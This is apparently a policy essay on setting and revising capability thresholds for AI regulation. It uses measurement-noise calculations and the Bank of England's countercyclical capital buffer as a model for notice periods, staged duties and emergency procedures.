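Anthropic's original policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold set in advance. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that these thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company's researchers could not tell whether the models had passed it.

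Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, since a person who gets correct answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the studies finish.

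The definition of the threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous in version 3.0, which set it at AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These differ because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. In the company's example, if developers normally gain a factor of 9 each year from more computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate means a factor of 81 in one year, or two years' worth of gains.

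Version 3.4 dealt with another case, in which progress from other sources slows down but help from AI keeps the overall rate constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though AI would be responsible for much of the progress, because the trend might well continue at the same speed. To apply the rule, someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, which no benchmark can measure. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

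A threshold that triggers expensive requirements also gives a company a reason not to see that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy, since a higher level under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If a regulator makes the decision instead, the company can no longer judge its own case, but it still has a motive to dispute the result. In the ambiguous cases so far, Anthropic applied the safeguards while it was still uncertain. A regulator could also impose inexpensive duties before it was certain, but a company facing an expensive one would probably go to court.

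### How noise makes a fixed threshold erratic

Even if the definition is clear, measurement error can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Suppose a model's true score is 149, the threshold is 150 and each measurement has a standard error of 2, close to the estimate of 2.1 for recent ECI scores. The threshold is half a standard error above the true score, so if errors are normally distributed, the model has a 31% chance of scoring above the threshold in any one review. Over four independent reviews, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.69^4, or 77%. The model's legal status would change an average of 1.3 times over those four reviews, even if the model itself stayed the same.

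If the regulator acts only on a score of 153 or more, which is 1.5 standard errors above the threshold, the model will trigger action only when its measured score is at least 2 standard errors above its true score. The chance of that is 2.3% in one review and 9% at least once in four. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| True score | At least 150 in one review | At least 150 in any of four | At least 153 in one review | At least 153 in any of four |
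|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 31% | 77% | 2% | 9% |
| 151 | 69% | 99% | 16% | 50% |
| 153 | 93% | Over 99% | 50% | 94% |
| 155 | 99% | Over 99% | 84% | Over 99% |

The margin delays action on models that really are above the line. The reviews have an even chance of missing a model at 151 for a whole year, and the first review misses a model at 153 half the time. If the best ECI score rises 15.5 points a year, three points are about ten weeks of progress, or about five weeks at 29 points a year. The developer's next model may therefore cross the higher line anyway, but the model that was missed could stay on sale in the meantime.

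The four reviews are independent only if their errors are independent. A regulator that repeats the same test on the same model will often repeat the same error, which brings the yearly chance for the model at 149 closer to 31%. Replacing the tests every quarter introduces new errors, which makes results against a fixed threshold more erratic.

Another rule would require two consecutive scores of at least 150. The model at 149 would then have a 23% chance of coming under the duties within four reviews, and the model at 151 would have a 77% chance. This rule catches more models that belong above the line than the three-point margin does, but it delays action by at least one quarter, even for a model at 170. A regulator could avoid the delay by acting at once on scores of 153 or more and retesting models that score between 150 and 153 during the same review. Retesting reduces the effect of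 luck in individual runs, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of tests.

The right margin depends on the duty. A false alarm does little harm when the duty is a short public report, so the regulator could set the cutoff at 147, which would cover a model at 151 in 98% of reviews. It could reserve an expensive restriction for models at 153 or above, unless the danger is severe enough to justify more false alarms. The regulator could also keep a duty in place until the model scores below 147, which would prevent most switching back and forth.

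### The Bank of England's capital buffer

British banking rules already combine a quarterly review with protection against erratic requirements. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorbs losses. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can increase an extra layer of capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when financial risks build up and reduce it when banks need to absorb losses.

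HM Treasury's *The Capital Buffers and Macro-prudential Measures Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since July 31, 2025, requires the committee to set the rate at least quarterly, in multiples of 0.25 percentage points. An increase binds banks after 12 months unless exceptional circumstances justify an earlier date, and the Bank must publish those circumstances. The Bank also publishes the reasons for each quarter's rate. A cut takes effect immediately, and the committee must give an indicative period in which it expects no increase, though it may change its mind.

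Most reviews lead to no change. Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026) reports that the Bank of England kept its countercyclical capital buffer rate at 2% on November 26, 2026. The Financial Policy Committee chose that rate in July 2022 and has left it unchanged through more than four years of quarterly reviews. The Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023) explains that the committee doesn't try to fine-tune the rate because frequent changes make it harder for banks to plan their capital.

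The year's notice also lets the committee reverse an increase before banks have to meet it. In March 2016 it announced an increase from 0% to 0.5% that would take effect on March 29, 2017, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Countercyclical Buffer Rate Increased from 2017* (2016). That July, after the Brexit referendum, it cut the rate back to 0%. In September the committee repeated that it expected to keep the rate at 0% until at least June 2017 (JD Supra), and it did. When it then raised the rate to 0.5%, it also forecast a further increase to 1% in November if the outlook didn't change materially (FXStreet's *BOE FSR* (2017)), and it made that increase as forecast. An AI regulator that discovered a faulty link between two tests during a notice period could similarly withdraw the change before a developer had to comply.

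Some evidence suggests that predictable increases put little burden on companies. The Bank of England cites work by Couaillier and others, which found that the cost of insuring banks against default fell after increases in the buffer, while bank valuations didn't change in response. The Bank warns that such studies may understate the burden, because banks and investors often expect an increase and have already adjusted to it. Adjusting in advance is still a burden, but companies can do it gradually.

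A bank that falls short of its total buffers faces limits on payouts that tighten as the shortfall grows. It may pay out at most 60% of its profits if it meets at least three quarters of the requirement, then 40%, 20% and finally nothing. An AI law could also add duties in steps, for example a public report at a score of 150, an outside audit at 153 and limits on internal use at 156. A measurement error of two points would then move a company by at most one step, rather than from no duties to all of them.

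### Where the comparison fails

In banking, urgent changes usually loosen requirements. When a shock hits, the committee cuts the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The regulator of individual banks wants the same fast cuts and slow increases for another buffer, which it could cut to zero in a shock and rebuild over several years with 12 months' notice for each stage (Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026)). An AI regulator may instead need to tighten requirements urgently, because a new model can suddenly turn out to be dangerous. If it copied the banking rule, it could loosen requirements quickly but would be slow to make these more urgent changes.

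A year's notice would also be far too long at the current pace. The evidence behind a measure would be up to 16.6 months old when it took effect, and the best time horizon could grow 24-fold in that time. With three months' notice, the growth would be about fourfold.

The Bank allows a year because banks can raise capital most cheaply by keeping more of their profits, which takes time. The time needed to meet AI duties varies much more, so a single notice period would be too long for some duties and too short for others. A developer can restrict access to a model in a day and run an extra test in a few weeks, but it may need years to protect its model weights against the most capable governments. Anthropic cites a RAND report that described the highest level of such security as "currently not possible".

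Banks can also protect themselves by holding more capital than required. A developer can't know a new model's score before training it, so it can't reliably keep a similar margin below a capability threshold. The closest alternative is to prepare the next level of safeguards early.

The more useful lesson is that the Bank keeps a buffer in place even when risks are average. In 2019, the committee noted that many of its warning signs before the 2008 financial crisis had appeared only in 2004 or later. Because an increase normally takes effect after a year, it doubted that it could have recognized the danger and raised the buffer from 1% in time. It therefore treats about 2% as the normal rate. An AI regulator could likewise keep basic duties in force for developers approaching a threshold, such as logging internal use and keeping a version of each model ready for testers. The regulator could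 then tighten the rules quickly because developers would have less new work to do, but some developers would prepare for stricter rules that never came.

### Notice periods, freezes and emergencies

The following schedule adapts these ideas to quarterly AI reviews. The periods are judgment calls, and a regulator would have to adjust them to the duty in question.

| Change | Notice | Models already in training |
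|---|---|---|
| Relaxing a threshold or duty | None | Benefit at once |
| Replacing a saturated test with a linked one | 1 month | Take the new test |
| Tightening a threshold by a small, preset amount | 3 months | Keep the old threshold for up to 6 months |
| Adding a duty | 3 months, or longer if compliance takes longer | Exempt for up to 6 months |
| Emergency tightening | None | Covered at once |

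Freezing the requirements for models already in training addresses developers' most reasonable complaint, that the rules changed after they had committed the money. But it is hard to decide when a model still counts as the same one. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than its GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although their pretraining losses were nearly equal. If a freeze covered everything built on one pretraining run, a company could make a model much more capable under the old rules. Developers could instead register each run and its expected score when training starts. They would lose the protection if the model exceeded that score by more than 5 points. The six-month limit would stop companies from registering runs years in advance.

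Developers' reports also need a cutoff date for evidence. Since July, Anthropic's risk reports have covered its models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add last-minute changes. A regulator could accept the same cutoff for developers' reports and judge each report by the rules in force on its cutoff date.

Published forecasts would help developers plan runs that haven't started. Suppose a regulator has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and plans to lower it in line with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. It could forecast thresholds of 6.4 × 10^25 in three months, 4.1 × 10^25 in six, 2.6 × 10^25 in nine and 1.7 × 10^25 in twelve. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would know that the law probably won't cover the model if it comes out in three months but probably will if it comes out in six. Because estimates of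 efficiency gains vary widely, the regulator should publish a range and say what evidence would change the forecast.

Companies can also use a forecast to rush out models before a new threshold takes effect. The developer in this example might skip some tests to launch within three months. The regulator can remove most of the advantage of launching early by applying the new threshold to models already on sale, after a short transition, as well as to later releases.

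The regulator needs an emergency procedure, because these protections could otherwise prevent it from acting on a plainly dangerous model. A serious incident or a test result far above the threshold would justify using it, but a score of 151 against a threshold of 150 would not. If officials used the procedure every quarter, developers could no longer rely on the ordinary notice periods. The regulator should therefore have to publish its reasons, as the Bank of England must when it shortens the 12 months, and the emergency rule should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless a full review confirms it.

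The emergency route should also cover models that a company uses only internally, since they can cause harm before release. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, but in an emergency a regulator would need to know within a day or two.
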